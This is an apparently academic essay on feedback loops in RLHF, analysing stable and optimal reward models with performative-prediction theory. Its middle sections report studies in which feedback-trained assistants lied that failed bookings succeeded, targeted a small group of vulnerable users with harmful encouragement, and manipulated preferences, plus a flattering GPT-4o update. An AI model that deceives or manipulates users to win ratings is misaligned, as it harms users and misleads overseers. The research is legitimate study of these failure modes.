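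In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a feature x of −1, and the rest have +1. The bank's model has a single parameter φ between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + exp(−φx)), so a higher prediction for one group means a lower one for the other. With data on everyone, the best fit is φ = 0. But for any positive φ, the bank lends only to the group with x = +1. Since they all repay, the best fit to the observed data is φ = B, and further retraining keeps it there. The bank ends up as far from the true stable point as the parameter range allows, even though nobody reacts to the model.

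The proposed remedy is to assume the worst about rejected applicants, within a plausible range for their probability of repaying. This keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the true stable point, and in a simulated lending market it came closer to that point than the competing methods did. A method that reused data from earlier deployments did no better than training on accepted applicants alone, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that pooled data worked best. The difference probably comes from how the data are generated. A bank with a fixed cut-off may never lend to some kinds of applicant, but a language model samples at random, and its early versions write many responses that later versions rarely produce.

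The result needs some care when applied to RLHF. In lending, D(φ) describes a population that includes the rejected applicants, whereas in RLHF it contains only responses that the policy samples. Missing labels on other responses therefore don't by themselves move the stable point; they just leave the reward model untested on those responses.

The stable point does move if labels are systematically missing for some of the sampled responses. Suppose w is 0.6 but labellers skip half of the explanation prompts because long answers take longer to read. Explanations then make up only 43% of the labelled data, and φ falls from 0.2 to −0.14. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings create the same problem because users choose which responses to rate. Bai and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest level of preference. Such a filter is likely to remove more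 of the data as policies improve and their responses become harder to tell apart.

### Crowdworkers in a weekly loop

Bai and colleagues' 2022 project is an early example of a loop with people in it. For about five weeks, the team updated its policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to them. The crowdworkers wrote whatever messages they liked, saw two responses at each turn, and picked one to continue the conversation.

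The policy partly determines the prompts in such a loop. By the third turn, the prompt includes two earlier responses, and the crowdworker has written each new message in reaction to them. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons. The ideal loop's assumption of a fixed prompt distribution therefore fails within a single conversation, even if the same people ask the same opening questions every week.

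Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, which makes it harder to judge how well the loop worked. Because they discouraged repetition, experienced workers may have had more esoteric conversations over time. They also suggest that workers may have come to expect more after weeks of talking mostly to better models. This is one possible reason they give for why the gaps between models were narrower than in an earlier test, though they consider a change in the sampling method the main one.

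The project can't separate these effects, but developers could do so by keeping a fixed set of prompts and response pairs and having the same labellers judge them again in each round. If the verdicts change by more than the labellers' usual inconsistency, the labellers have changed. If the verdicts hold steady while the refitted reward model changes, the reason is the new prompts, the new responses or the fitting.

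### Misled raters and changed raters

A policy can also affect the labels by misleading the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through safety training. In each iteration, they collected its conversations with another language model playing the user, took thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the policy on those ratings without a separate reward model.

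Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. In another setting, a therapy-style chatbot, adding standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

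When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant still learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. The one-parameter reward model above couldn't do this, because feedback from the other 98% would outweigh theirs. A model that can distinguish between kinds of prompt is less vulnerable to a change in w, but it can also learn a separate strategy for each kind of user.

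However, these experiments don't show people changing, because the simulated users followed the same instructions in every iteration. The probability of a thumbs-up for a given conversation never changed, which satisfies the ideal loop's assumption about labellers, and the distribution map still exists. But fresh labels can't be relied on to correct the reward model. If users can't see that a booking has failed, they will approve of the lie that it succeeded in every round, and a reward model that scores the lie highly will be stable.

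Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with people, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a concurrent user study by Wen and colleagues, which they summarize as finding that RLHF can lead models to mislead human annotators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the policy usually has no information about the individual annotator. An exception they give is Bai and colleagues' set-up, where a conversation can reveal a lot about the person judging it.

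The people themselves can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theory of systems whose actions alter what a person wants. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who initially rates this at −100 but after exposure rates it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

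Retraining the reward model at intervals may not help, because once Bob has been converted, he will ask to stay as he is. In performative prediction terms, this is a stable point, and the new data contains no sign that Bob once wanted something else. Carroll and colleagues support this with constructed examples, which show that it could happen but not how often it does. They also argue that ordinary RLHF can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

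### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI explained in early May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

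OpenAI's account describes a change in how it combined its reward signals. Users may have liked agreeable answers just as much before the update. If so, the developers shifted weight from one group of judges to another, much like moving w from 0.6 to 0.4, and no one's preferences needed to change. A performative effect would require the flattering model to have altered what users later asked for or approved of. OpenAI withdrew the model quickly, which left little time for that, and its account provides no evidence that it happened.

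### Where the original theory fits best

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that solving any performative prediction problem requires some information about the distribution map. The bank can get this information only by deploying a model. Developers can get it in-house for the part of the RLHF loop in which a reward model shapes a policy, because they control the training and can rerun it. People's reactions are the closest match to the theory of all the changes in the data between rounds, because developers can't rerun a population of users.

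Suppose labellers' tastes drift toward what they have been reading. They value a long response at u and a short one at −u, so the refit gives φ = u. If they keep reading one policy's responses for long enough, u settles at c tanh(φ/τ), where c measures how easily their tastes move. The loop becomes

$$\phi'=c\tanh(\phi/\tau)$$

which differs from the prompt-selection loop only in its sign. At c = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the loop no longer alternates. Starting from a slight preference for long responses, φ rises to 0.395 and the policy ends up writing 83% long responses. From an equally slight preference for short ones, it ends up writing 83% short. Either way, the reward model matches the labellers' tastes exactly. An even split also reproduces itself, but any small tilt away from it grows by about 20% in the first round.

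This map assumes that developers wait until tastes have settled. If tastes move only a fifth of the way there each week and the team refits weekly, the new labels depend on last week's tastes as well as on φ. The original theory doesn't allow for this dependence on past tastes, so the analogy is imperfect even here. In this example the loop still ends up in the same places, but more slowly, with a small tilt growing by about 4% a week instead of 20% a round.

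Whether tastes lock in depends on whether c/τ is above 1. Developers choose τ, but c is a property of people. Developers can measure c only by deploying a policy and watching how people's judgements change. None of the studies above has measured it in real labellers.

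## Whether stable points still exist

A reward model is stable if refitting it on the data it causes returns the same reward model. This definition assumes that φ alone determines the data. In a working RLHF loop, the data also depend on inherited weights and optimizer state, on chance, and on the prompts and people in each round. Weaker forms of stability may still exist. The reward model and the training state could both stop changing. A noisy loop could keep changing while the long-run frequency of each state stays steady. Or a sequence of reward models could do as well on average as any single model fitted to the same data, even if none of them is stable.

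### A reward model and a training state at rest

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add memory to the theory with a *transition map*:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\phi_t)$$

Here d_{t−1} is the previous round's data distribution, φ_t is the newly deployed model, and d_t is the resulting distribution. The map from d_{t−1} and φ_t to d_t is the same in every round. A *stable pair* is a distribution d and a model φ such that deploying φ leaves d unchanged and φ is the best fit to d. The original theory is the special case in which d_t depends only on φ_t.

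Their convergence theorem assumes that the new data move by at most ε times the change in the old data plus ε times the change in the model. If the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, retraining converges to a unique stable pair whenever

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

To see why, compare two loops whose data and models are a total distance x apart. After one round their data are at most εx apart, so their refitted models are at most εxβ/γ apart. The new total is at most ε(1 + β/γ)x, which is less than x if the condition holds.

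This condition is stricter than the original εβ/γ < 1 because memory can amplify a model's effect. If developers keep deploying the same φ and ε is below 1, the data settle at a distribution that depends only on φ. Brown and colleagues show that this long-run distribution moves by at most ε/(1 − ε) per unit change in φ. Substituting ε/(1 − ε) for ε in the original condition and rearranging gives the new one. The theorem for pairs therefore applies the original condition to each model's long-run distribution.

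In one example, a model predicts a single number y under squared loss. If its prediction is φ, the next outcome is 1 + εy + εφ. Refitting sets φ to the latest outcome, so each round replaces φ with 1 + 2εφ. At ε = 0.4, φ converges to 5. At ε = 0.6, φ goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing, and no stable pair exists in the allowed range of φ ≥ 1. Without the memory term εy, φ would converge to 2.5 at ε = 0.6.

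This framework assumes that the past affects the next round only through the last round's data, which isn't true of RLHF. Suppose two teams have policies that write 73% long responses (z = 0.5 in the two-style example), and both now train against φ = 0.25 with τ = 0.5. One team measures KL from the original policy at z = 0, and the other from its current policy. The first team's policy stays at 73%, while the second team's moves to 88%. Both teams had the same last-round data, reward model and KL coefficient, so no transition map on data distributions can describe both. The optimizer's running averages can cause the same problem, since they affect the next update without affecting the current responses.

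The remedy is to include the policy's weights, the reference policy and the optimizer's running averages in the state s. A reward model φ and a state s form a stable point if training against φ from s returns s, and φ is the best fit to judgements of the resulting responses. This definition assumes that the algorithm, the settings, the rule for choosing prompts, the labellers and the random choices stay fixed.

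Under fairly general conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one stable pair of policy weights and reward model. It applies if the weights stay within a closed ball, training responds continuously to the starting state and the reward model, and refitting the reward model gives a unique result that varies continuously with the policy. But the loop may never reach a stable pair. The convergence theorem requires training to bring any two starting states closer together. Neural networks violate this because equivalent training steps never bring together two copies of a policy that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

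Even where the theorem's condition makes sense, it can be much stricter than necessary. In the warm-started two-style loop with τ = 0.5, each run covers a fraction k of the distance to the optimum. If we measure the distance between policies by z, then ε is the larger of 1 − k and k/τ. Its lowest value is 2/3, at k = 1/3, but the condition requires ε to be below 1/2. So no k satisfies the condition, although the loop converges for every k below 2/3.

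If a policy and a reward model φ form a resting pair, the loop will repeat itself as long as nothing changes. The reward model alone doesn't guarantee this, because the same φ combined with a different policy may not be at rest. With a last-policy reference, a reward model can belong to a continuum of resting pairs or to none.

### Populations have memory too

Memory alone doesn't take a loop outside the wider theory of performative prediction. Borrowers also remember earlier credit models, so inherited state may be a poor reason to treat RLHF as a special case. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction with memory is closer to a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which each action affects the situation in which the next is taken.

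Brown and colleagues give two examples of populations that respond slowly. In the first, several groups each react to a model from a different number of rounds ago, because news of the model reaches them late. In the second, a fraction δ of the data reflects the response to the newest model and the rest carries over from the previous round. In both cases, if the bank keeps the same model, the population eventually reaches the D(φ) of the original theory. For the first example, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges under the original condition, εβ/γ < 1.

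Slow responses can even help the loop converge. With a = 1 and τ = 0.5, the two-style loop cycles if the data respond fully to each new reward model, but it converges if only a fraction δ of the data responds each round, for any δ below 2/3. The same threshold applies to a warm-started policy that covers a fraction k of the distance to its optimum, so a partly trained policy and a slow population are very similar under a fixed reference.

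Brown and colleagues also simulated a credit market with three groups that responded at different speeds. At the two weaker of three response strengths, a bank that waited for every group to catch up before retraining needed fewer refits but more rounds than one that retrained every round. In RLHF, waiting for the policy to settle means training it for longer against the same reward model. This can do harm in the two-style loop, which converges if one warm-started run per refit covers half the distance to the optimum, but cycles if two runs per refit cover three quarters of it.

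The objection holds for memory that fades, but a last-policy reference has memory that doesn't. If developers keep training against the same nonzero φ, each round adds φ/τ to z, so z never settles and there is no long-run D(φ) to recover.

People can also have hidden states, such as what they expect from a chatbot, that don't show in their current behaviour. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify whether a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is, and advise reading their guarantees as conditional. For policy training, developers can at least restore a saved state and test whether the same reward model leads to the same result.

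### Long-run frequencies in a noisy loop

If each round draws new random seeds and prompts, even a loop that starts at a resting pair will move away from it. The probability of finding the loop in each state can still stay constant, where the state now includes φ as well as everything the policy inherits. If the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, the loop is a *Markov chain*. A *stationary distribution* is a distribution over states that another round leaves unchanged. In the noisy two-style loop with a/τ below 1, for example, φ keeps moving around zero, but its long-run spread is constant.

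*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) applies this idea to the data. For each fixed model φ, the data follow a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, which takes the place of D(φ). In the paper's main example, a random subset of loan applicants learns about the current model each round, and each adjusts their features a little in response. The bank then samples one applicant. The chain's state contains every applicant's current features, including those the bank doesn't see, so this framework can handle hidden state. For RLHF, the hidden part would be the policy's weights and the optimizer's averages.

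The model takes one gradient step after each sample, without waiting for the chain to settle, and the applicants respond to the new version. Li and Wai assume the usual strong convexity and smoothness, and some regularity conditions on the chain. They show that if εβ/γ is below 1, the expected squared distance from the stable point is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting point and shrinks to zero. The other is proportional to the size of the gradient step, by a factor that grows with the noise and with the time the chain takes to settle. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the expected squared distance falls at the same rate. If they stay the same size, the theorem guarantees only that φ ends up fluctuating near the stable point.

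They checked this by estimating the mean of a variable when that mean, 10 + 0.1φ, depends on the estimate φ. The stable estimate was therefore 11.1. Each observation was a weighted average of the previous one and a fresh draw. The squared error fell in proportion to 1/t, as it did when every observation was a fresh draw. In a credit simulation, convergence was slightly slower when applicants adapted more slowly.

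This theorem covers a reward model that changes a little after each batch, not one that developers refit from scratch each round. Li and Wai note that the stable point may not be well defined without strong convexity. They then prove the weaker result that a measure of the performative risk's slope becomes small, apart from a remainder that depends on how strongly the data change with the model.

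A loop has a stationary distribution only if something keeps its state from drifting away. The last-policy loop with noisy refits has none when labellers like both styles equally, because the spread of z keeps growing. The recipe must also stay constant. If a team changes the learning rate or the prompt mix at will, the transition probabilities change too, and there may be no distribution over states that stays the same.

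Even when a stationary distribution exists, a team may never run the loop long enough to see it. In the earlier example where labellers' tastes drift toward what they read, the loop settles near φ = 0.395 or φ = −0.395. Noise can occasionally move it from one to the other, so its unique long-run distribution gives each side half the probability. If the noise is small, a crossing can take thousands of rounds, so a team that runs ten will probably see only one side.

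The reward models in a stationary distribution can be poor. The deterministic two-style loop at τ = 0.5 alternates between φ = +0.957 and φ = −0.957. Giving each value a probability of one half is stationary because each round swaps the two, but each reward model is a very poor fit to the responses it causes.

### When a single stable model is too hard to find

Even when D(φ) is a function and a stable reward model exists, finding it can be infeasible. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. It includes finding Nash equilibria, in which no player of a game can gain by changing only their own strategy.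 The result holds even with a quadratic loss and an affine distribution map (linear plus a constant).

The core of the argument is short. Let the loss be ½‖φ‖² − φ·z, and let deploying φ produce a single data point z = g(φ). The best fit to that point is g(φ) itself, so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any function F whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

$$g(\phi)=(1-\lambda)\,\phi+\lambda F(\phi)$$

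This g has the same fixed points as F, but it barely moves φ when λ is small. If F changes by at most 10 times the change in φ and λ is 0.01, then εβ/γ is at most 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09. A retraining problem just above the threshold can therefore be as hard as finding fixed points in general. However, with this λ, getting within a given distance of a fixed point of F requires an answer 100 times as accurate for g.

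Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about computation. If a method can get information about the loop only by choosing a model and observing the result of the refit, the number of refits it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Efficient methods exist when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a very small amount relative to the required accuracy, so the transition from easy to hard is abrupt.

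A stronger regularisation penalty would raise γ and bring the ratio below 1, but they warn that this could eliminate the meaningful stable points. In RLHF, developers could instead lower ε by raising τ.

These are worst-case results. The two-style loop at τ = 0.5 has a ratio of 2, yet moving φ halfway to each refit easily finds its stable point. But real reward models have millions of parameters, and with a small τ their ratio could be far above 1. The general theory then doesn't guarantee that a team could find a stable point.

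### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by asking for a stable *mixture*, which is a probability distribution μ over models. A mixture is stable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi)\;\le\;\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi')$$

The left side is each model's loss on the data it causes, and the right side is the loss of a single alternative φ′ on all of those data. Any amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the mixture's *stability gap*. When μ puts all its probability on one model, the condition is the ordinary definition of a stable point.

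The two-style cycle fails this test. Both +0.957 and −0.957 have a loss of about 3.75 on the data they produce. Over the whole cycle, half the responses are long and half are short, so the best single alternative is φ′ = 0, with a loss of 1, which is 2.75 lower. A loop can therefore repeat perfectly and still be far from stable, even as a mixture.

Farina and Perdomo show how to obtain a stable mixture from *online learning*, the study of learners that choose a model each round and only then see the loss. A learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, whatever losses it faces. They prove that if such a learner trains on performative data, the equal-weight mixture of its models φ₁, …, φ_T has a stability gap of at most Regret/T, in expectation over the data. The theorem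 holds however the models influence the data.

Refitting on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded, but refitting on the latest data alone is not, as the cycle shows. In the two-style loop at τ = 0.5, pooling the data from every round removes the cycle. Starting from 0.5, φ moves to −0.762, 0.074 and 0.0004, then stays close to zero. The stability gap of the mixture is 0.75 after four rounds and 0.03 after 100, because the bad early rounds become a smaller part of the average.

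Refitting on all past data also works where no single stable model exists. In the road-forecast example, it brings the forecast to ½, and the mixture of past forecasts becomes stable.

It is less clear what a mixture would mean in RLHF. Developers could keep the policies from every round and assign each conversation to one of them at random, which would reproduce the mixture of responses. Training one policy on the average score of all the reward models is a different method. Averaging the scores at the two ends of the cycle gives φ = 0 and an evenly split policy, which neither reward model produces on its own.

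Averaging parameters can sometimes turn a mixture into a single stable model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* proves that this works when the loss is strongly convex, εβ/γ is at most 1, and the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition based on gradients. When εβ/γ exceeds 1, the average may not be stable.

### Why the theorem needs no fixed map

Take any alternative model φ′. We want to bound how much better it would have done on average than the deployed models:

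$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\left[\ell(z;\phi_t)-\ell(z;\phi')\right]$$

The learner never observes these expected losses. It observes a sample z_t from D(φ_t) in each round. So split each expected difference into the difference on the actual sample and an error term V_t:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\left[\ell(z;\phi_t)-\ell(z;\phi')\right]-\left[\ell(z_t;\phi_t)-\ell(z_t;\phi')\right]$$

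By the definition of regret, the differences on the actual samples add up to at most the regret. The past fixes φ_t before the learner sees z_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(φ_t), so the error V_t has an expected value of zero given the past. The errors therefore form a *martingale difference sequence*, and their sum also has an expected value of zero. Dividing by T gives an expected gap of at most Regret/T.

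This proof never compares the data that two different models would cause, so it needs no bound on sensitivity. It also doesn't need the same D in every round, which lets Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data with memory. They replace D(φ_t) with a distribution D_t that can depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. The result is a *stable sequence*, in which the deployed models do as well on average as the best single model on the same data, apart from a gap that goes to zero.

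The extension comes much closer to RLHF than the other replacements. It allows warm starts, moving references, inherited optimizer state, and a learning rate or KL coefficient that can change every round. As stated, the theorem lets D_t depend only on past models, whereas a policy also depends on past seeds, prompts and samples. But the argument still works as long as each new batch is a fresh draw from a distribution that the past determines.

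A stable sequence is more general than a stable mixture but guarantees less, because it describes only one run, whereas developers could deploy the models in a stable mixture again and get the same data. If the data φ₁₀ produced depended partly on the policy inherited from round nine, deploying φ₁₀ later could produce different data. The data in a stable sequence also need not settle down. Suppose the share of explanation prompts alternates between 60% and 40%, in the example where the best φ is +0.2 for one mix and −0.2 for the other. Keeping φ at zero throughout is a stable sequence, because no single φ does better over both mixes, but zero is not the best fit in any round.

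### What the guarantee is worth for reward models

Known regret bounds mostly require a convex loss. For a γ-strongly convex loss with gradients no larger than G, refitting on all past data has regret at most (G²/2γ)(log T + 1). In the two-style loop, with φ between −1 and 1, this bound limits the gap to 2.39 after four rounds and 0.22 after 100. The four-round limit is only slightly below the cycle's gap of 2.75. Gradient descent on losses that are convex but not strongly convex has the slower 1/√T rate mentioned earlier.

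A reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is convex if only a linear output layer is trained on frozen features, but not if all the weights of a neural network are trained. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* shows that without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures can fail to exist. Its example is the loss 1 − (z − φ)², with φ between 0 and 1, for which some distribution map gives every mixture a gap of at least ¼. If the data point z always equals φ, for instance, every deployed model has the highest possible loss of 1, and any other model would do better on the same data.

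The same work gives a method that needs far fewer deployments when the loss is convex. The number of deployments grows with the parameter count times the logarithm of the accuracy required, and a lower bound shows that no method can reach very accurate solutions with many fewer. For a 70-million-parameter reward model, that would mean at least tens of millions of rounds. Whether the method extends to data with memory is an open question.

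Pooling data worked in Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, which fits the theory because pooling is the no-regret method in the two-style loop. But their reward models were neural networks, and they measured success by the true quality of the responses, which the theorem does not cover.

Farina and Perdomo state the theorem for deterministic learners, whose past data fully determine the next model. Reward-model training usually uses random initial weights and a random data order, but this is probably a minor obstacle. If the seed is fixed before the new data arrive and the regret bound holds for every seed, the errors V_t still have an expected value of zero. A bound that holds only for typical seeds would give a weaker result.

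The policy can also swing widely while the stability gap is small. At Wolf and colleagues' τ of 0.0001, a φ of 0.001 makes nearly every response long. When the two-style loop refits on all past data, the swings in φ shrink roughly as 1/t, so they can take about 10,000 rounds to become as small as τ. Until then, the policy can keep switching between all long and all short responses. The mixture's gap still goes to zero, because a reward model with φ near zero has a loss near 1 whichever style the policy produces. Similarly, the road forecast approaches ½ while the road keeps alternating between empty and jammed.

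The comparison with other models also uses only the data that the loop collected. Suppose a last-policy loop has collapsed onto long responses and the developers fit the reward model to comparisons between them. Every φ fits these comparisons equally well, so the regret stops growing and the sequence counts as stable even if φ changes wildly from round to round. Labellers might strongly prefer short responses, but no comparison in the data includes one.

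## What an optimal point would mean

Unlike its stability, a reward model's optimality depends on the data that every alternative would have caused, including alternatives that nobody has trained a policy against. Those data are well defined if D(φ) is a function. In a loop with memory, we must first specify when the alternative would have come into use, what state it would have inherited, and how many rounds to count.

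### How far a stable point can be from an optimal one

Even with a fixed map, the two can lie far apart. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

$$\|\phi_{\mathrm{PO}}-\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\;\le\;\frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where L_z limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. To see why, call the distance between the two models d and start with the data that the stable model causes. The stable model is the best fit to these data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on them is higher by at least γd²/2. Switching the optimal model to its own data changes its loss by at most L_zεd. This change must make up the whole deficit, because the optimal model has the lower performative risk. So γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, which gives the bound.

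In the loan example, with φ between 0 and ½, the bound is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.133. For the ideal RLHF loop, ε is LB/τ, so the bound grows as τ shrinks and soon exceeds the whole range of possible parameters.

The bound can fail to rule out the worst possible outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all models. In a version with simple numbers, φ lies between −1 and 1, deploying φ produces a single data point z = 0.75φ, and the loss of a model φ′ is ½φ′² − φ′z. This loss is smallest at φ′ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies φ by 0.75 and the loop converges to 0. But the performative risk is ½φ² − 0.75φ² = −¼φ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1, so from any other starting point each round of retraining increases the risk.

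This happens in their example whenever ε is above γ/(2β), although retraining still converges if ε is below γ/β. Miller and colleagues also prove that the performative risk is convex if ε is below γ/(2β) and the data caused by an average of two models are never harder to predict than a mixture of the two models' data. Farina and Perdomo's open questions include which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal.

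The two-style loop can behave in the same way. Suppose labellers score every response +1, whatever its style, and the developers fit r = φf by squared loss with a fixed reference. The retraining map is then φ′ = tanh(φ/τ), and the performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\phi)=\phi^2-2\phi\tanh(\phi/\tau)+1$$

At τ = 1.5, retraining converges to φ = 0, where the policy writes both styles equally often and the loss is 1, higher than at any other φ between −1.5 and 1.5. The lowest loss, 0.83, is at φ = ±1.05, where the policy writes 80% of its responses in one style. The lower loss doesn't benefit labellers. A one-parameter reward model can't score both styles +1, so its loss is lower when the policy mostly writes the style the model scores correctly.

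To find an optimal point, Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map and then minimising the performative risk as if the estimate were exact. The ideal RLHF loop has a formula for the optimised policy, so in principle developers could label one large sample of the SFT policy's responses and reweight it by exp(r/τ)/Z to estimate the risk of a reward model they had never used. But at Wolf and colleagues' τ of 0.0001, nearly all the weight for each prompt would fall on the highest-scoring response in the sample.

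### Optimising a whole schedule

If a round inherits state s and uses settings λ, each reward model affects the data of later rounds as well as its own. There is then no single best φ to find. The natural replacement is the best schedule over T rounds:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\lambda_1,\dots,\phi_T,\lambda_T}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\phi_t),\qquad z_t\sim D(\phi_t,\,s_{t-1},\,\lambda_t)$$

The optimal point depends on T, the number of rounds that count. In the loop where every response is worth +1, with τ still at 1.5 and KL measured from the previous round's policy, the best reward model for one round is φ = 1.05, as before. For two rounds, the best schedule sets φ to about 1.25 in the first and 1.03 in the second.

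| | First φ | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for round 1 alone, then best for round 2 | 1.05 | 0.833 | 0.244 | 1.077 |
| Best for both rounds together | 1.25 | 0.857 | 0.189 | 1.046 |

The larger φ fits its own data worse, but it pushes the policy further toward long responses, which makes the second round easier to predict. After two rounds, 95% of the responses are long. A team that evaluates its reward models after every round would reject the better two-round schedule at the first evaluation.

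The answer also depends on which settings the schedule may change. If developers can change τ, they can set φ to 1 and lower τ until the policy writes only long responses, which reduces the loss to nearly zero in the first round. Any definition of an optimal reward model therefore has to specify the horizon, the starting policy and the settings that stay fixed.

### Policy regret

Online learning has a measure of performance for settings in which the data react to the learner. *Policy regret* compares the learner's total loss with the total loss of the best alternative, on the data that the alternative would have caused:

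$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\phi_t)\;-\;\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z'_t;\phi')$$

Here z′_t is the data round t would have produced if the developers had used φ′ in every round from the first. "Policy" means the learner's way of choosing models, not the language model. Farina and Perdomo's theorem uses ordinary regret, which evaluates φ′ on the data z_t that the loop actually collected.

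Ordinary regret can be zero while policy regret is large. Suppose the developers in the last-policy loop above keep φ at 0 for ten rounds. The policy stays at an even split, and the total loss is 10. No other φ fits those responses better, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if they had used a φ of about 1.05 throughout, the policy would soon have produced almost only long responses, and the total loss would have been about 1.2. The policy regret is therefore about 8.8.

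Low policy regret can also be impossible to achieve. Suppose one bad reward model in the first round narrows the policy so much that later training can't repair it. The alternative in the formula starts from the original policy and avoids the mistake, so the regret grows every round, whatever the developers do next. Some of Wolf and colleagues' warm-started runs looked like this. Developers could restore the original policy and start again, but the formula describes a harder problem, in which the learner can't restart.

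### An optimum for the reward model or for the policy

Performative risk measures how well the reward model predicts judgements. Developers mostly care about the quality of the policy's responses. In the examples so far, a lower risk didn't improve the responses, and it can also make them worse.

Suppose long responses are worth one point more than short ones, developers fit φ to comparisons, and τ is 0.5 with a fixed reference. The refit returns the correct φ of 0.5, so that is the stable point, where 12% of the policy's responses are short. The optimal point is at about 0.28. Labellers choose at random between two responses of the same style, which makes those comparisons the hardest to predict. If the reward model understates the preference for long responses, the policy writes more short ones, and labellers more often compare a long response with a short one. This lowers the average loss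 from 0.670 to 0.660, but it raises the share of short responses, the worse style, to 24%.

In a starker case, labellers give numerical scores to two styles, P and Q. They always score P at −1, and their scores for Q average +1 with a variance of 1. The developers use squared loss to fit a reward model that has a separate score for each style, and the policy writes only in the style with the higher reward model score.

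| Reward model | Policy writes | Loss on its own data | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = −1, Q = +1 (truthful) | Q | 1 | +1 |
| P = −1, Q = −2 | P | 0 | −1 |

Both reward models are stable, because neither could fit its own data better. The untruthful one is also optimal, because its loss is zero, the lowest possible. Its error about Q doesn't add to the loss, because the policy never writes Q. A refit could return any score for Q, but any score below −1 leads to the same policy and the same zero loss.

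A KL penalty helps with stability but not with optimality. If the reference policy writes both styles equally often and τ is 0.5, every policy writes some Q. With unlimited data, each refit then finds Q's correct score of +1, and the truthful model is the only stable one. Its performative risk is 0.98. A reward model that scores Q at −5 has a risk of only 0.012, because the resulting policy writes Q about once in 3,000 responses. Scoring Q even lower brings the risk closer to zero, so there is no optimal point unless the developers limit the scores.

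Developers could instead look for the reward model whose policy earns the highest true score. At τ = 0.5, the truthful model gives a policy that writes Q 98% of the time. A model that scores Q at +10 would be a poor predictor but would raise that share further. Under a KL penalty, neither objective selects the truthful reward model.

### When the policy moves first

The choice of objective is tied to who moves first. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds, so a good leader anticipates the response. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, the performative optimum is the bank's best choice when it leads and the applicants follow. In the RLHF equivalent, the reward model leads and the policy follows. If the only aim is to predict well, the untruthful model in the P and Q example is the best choice for the leader.

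Gauthier and colleagues reverse the order. The policy, with parameters θ, commits first, and the reward model responds with the best fit to that policy's responses. Let J(θ, φ) be the usual policy objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and let L(θ, φ) be the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. The policy maximises

$$F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}L(\theta,\phi)$$

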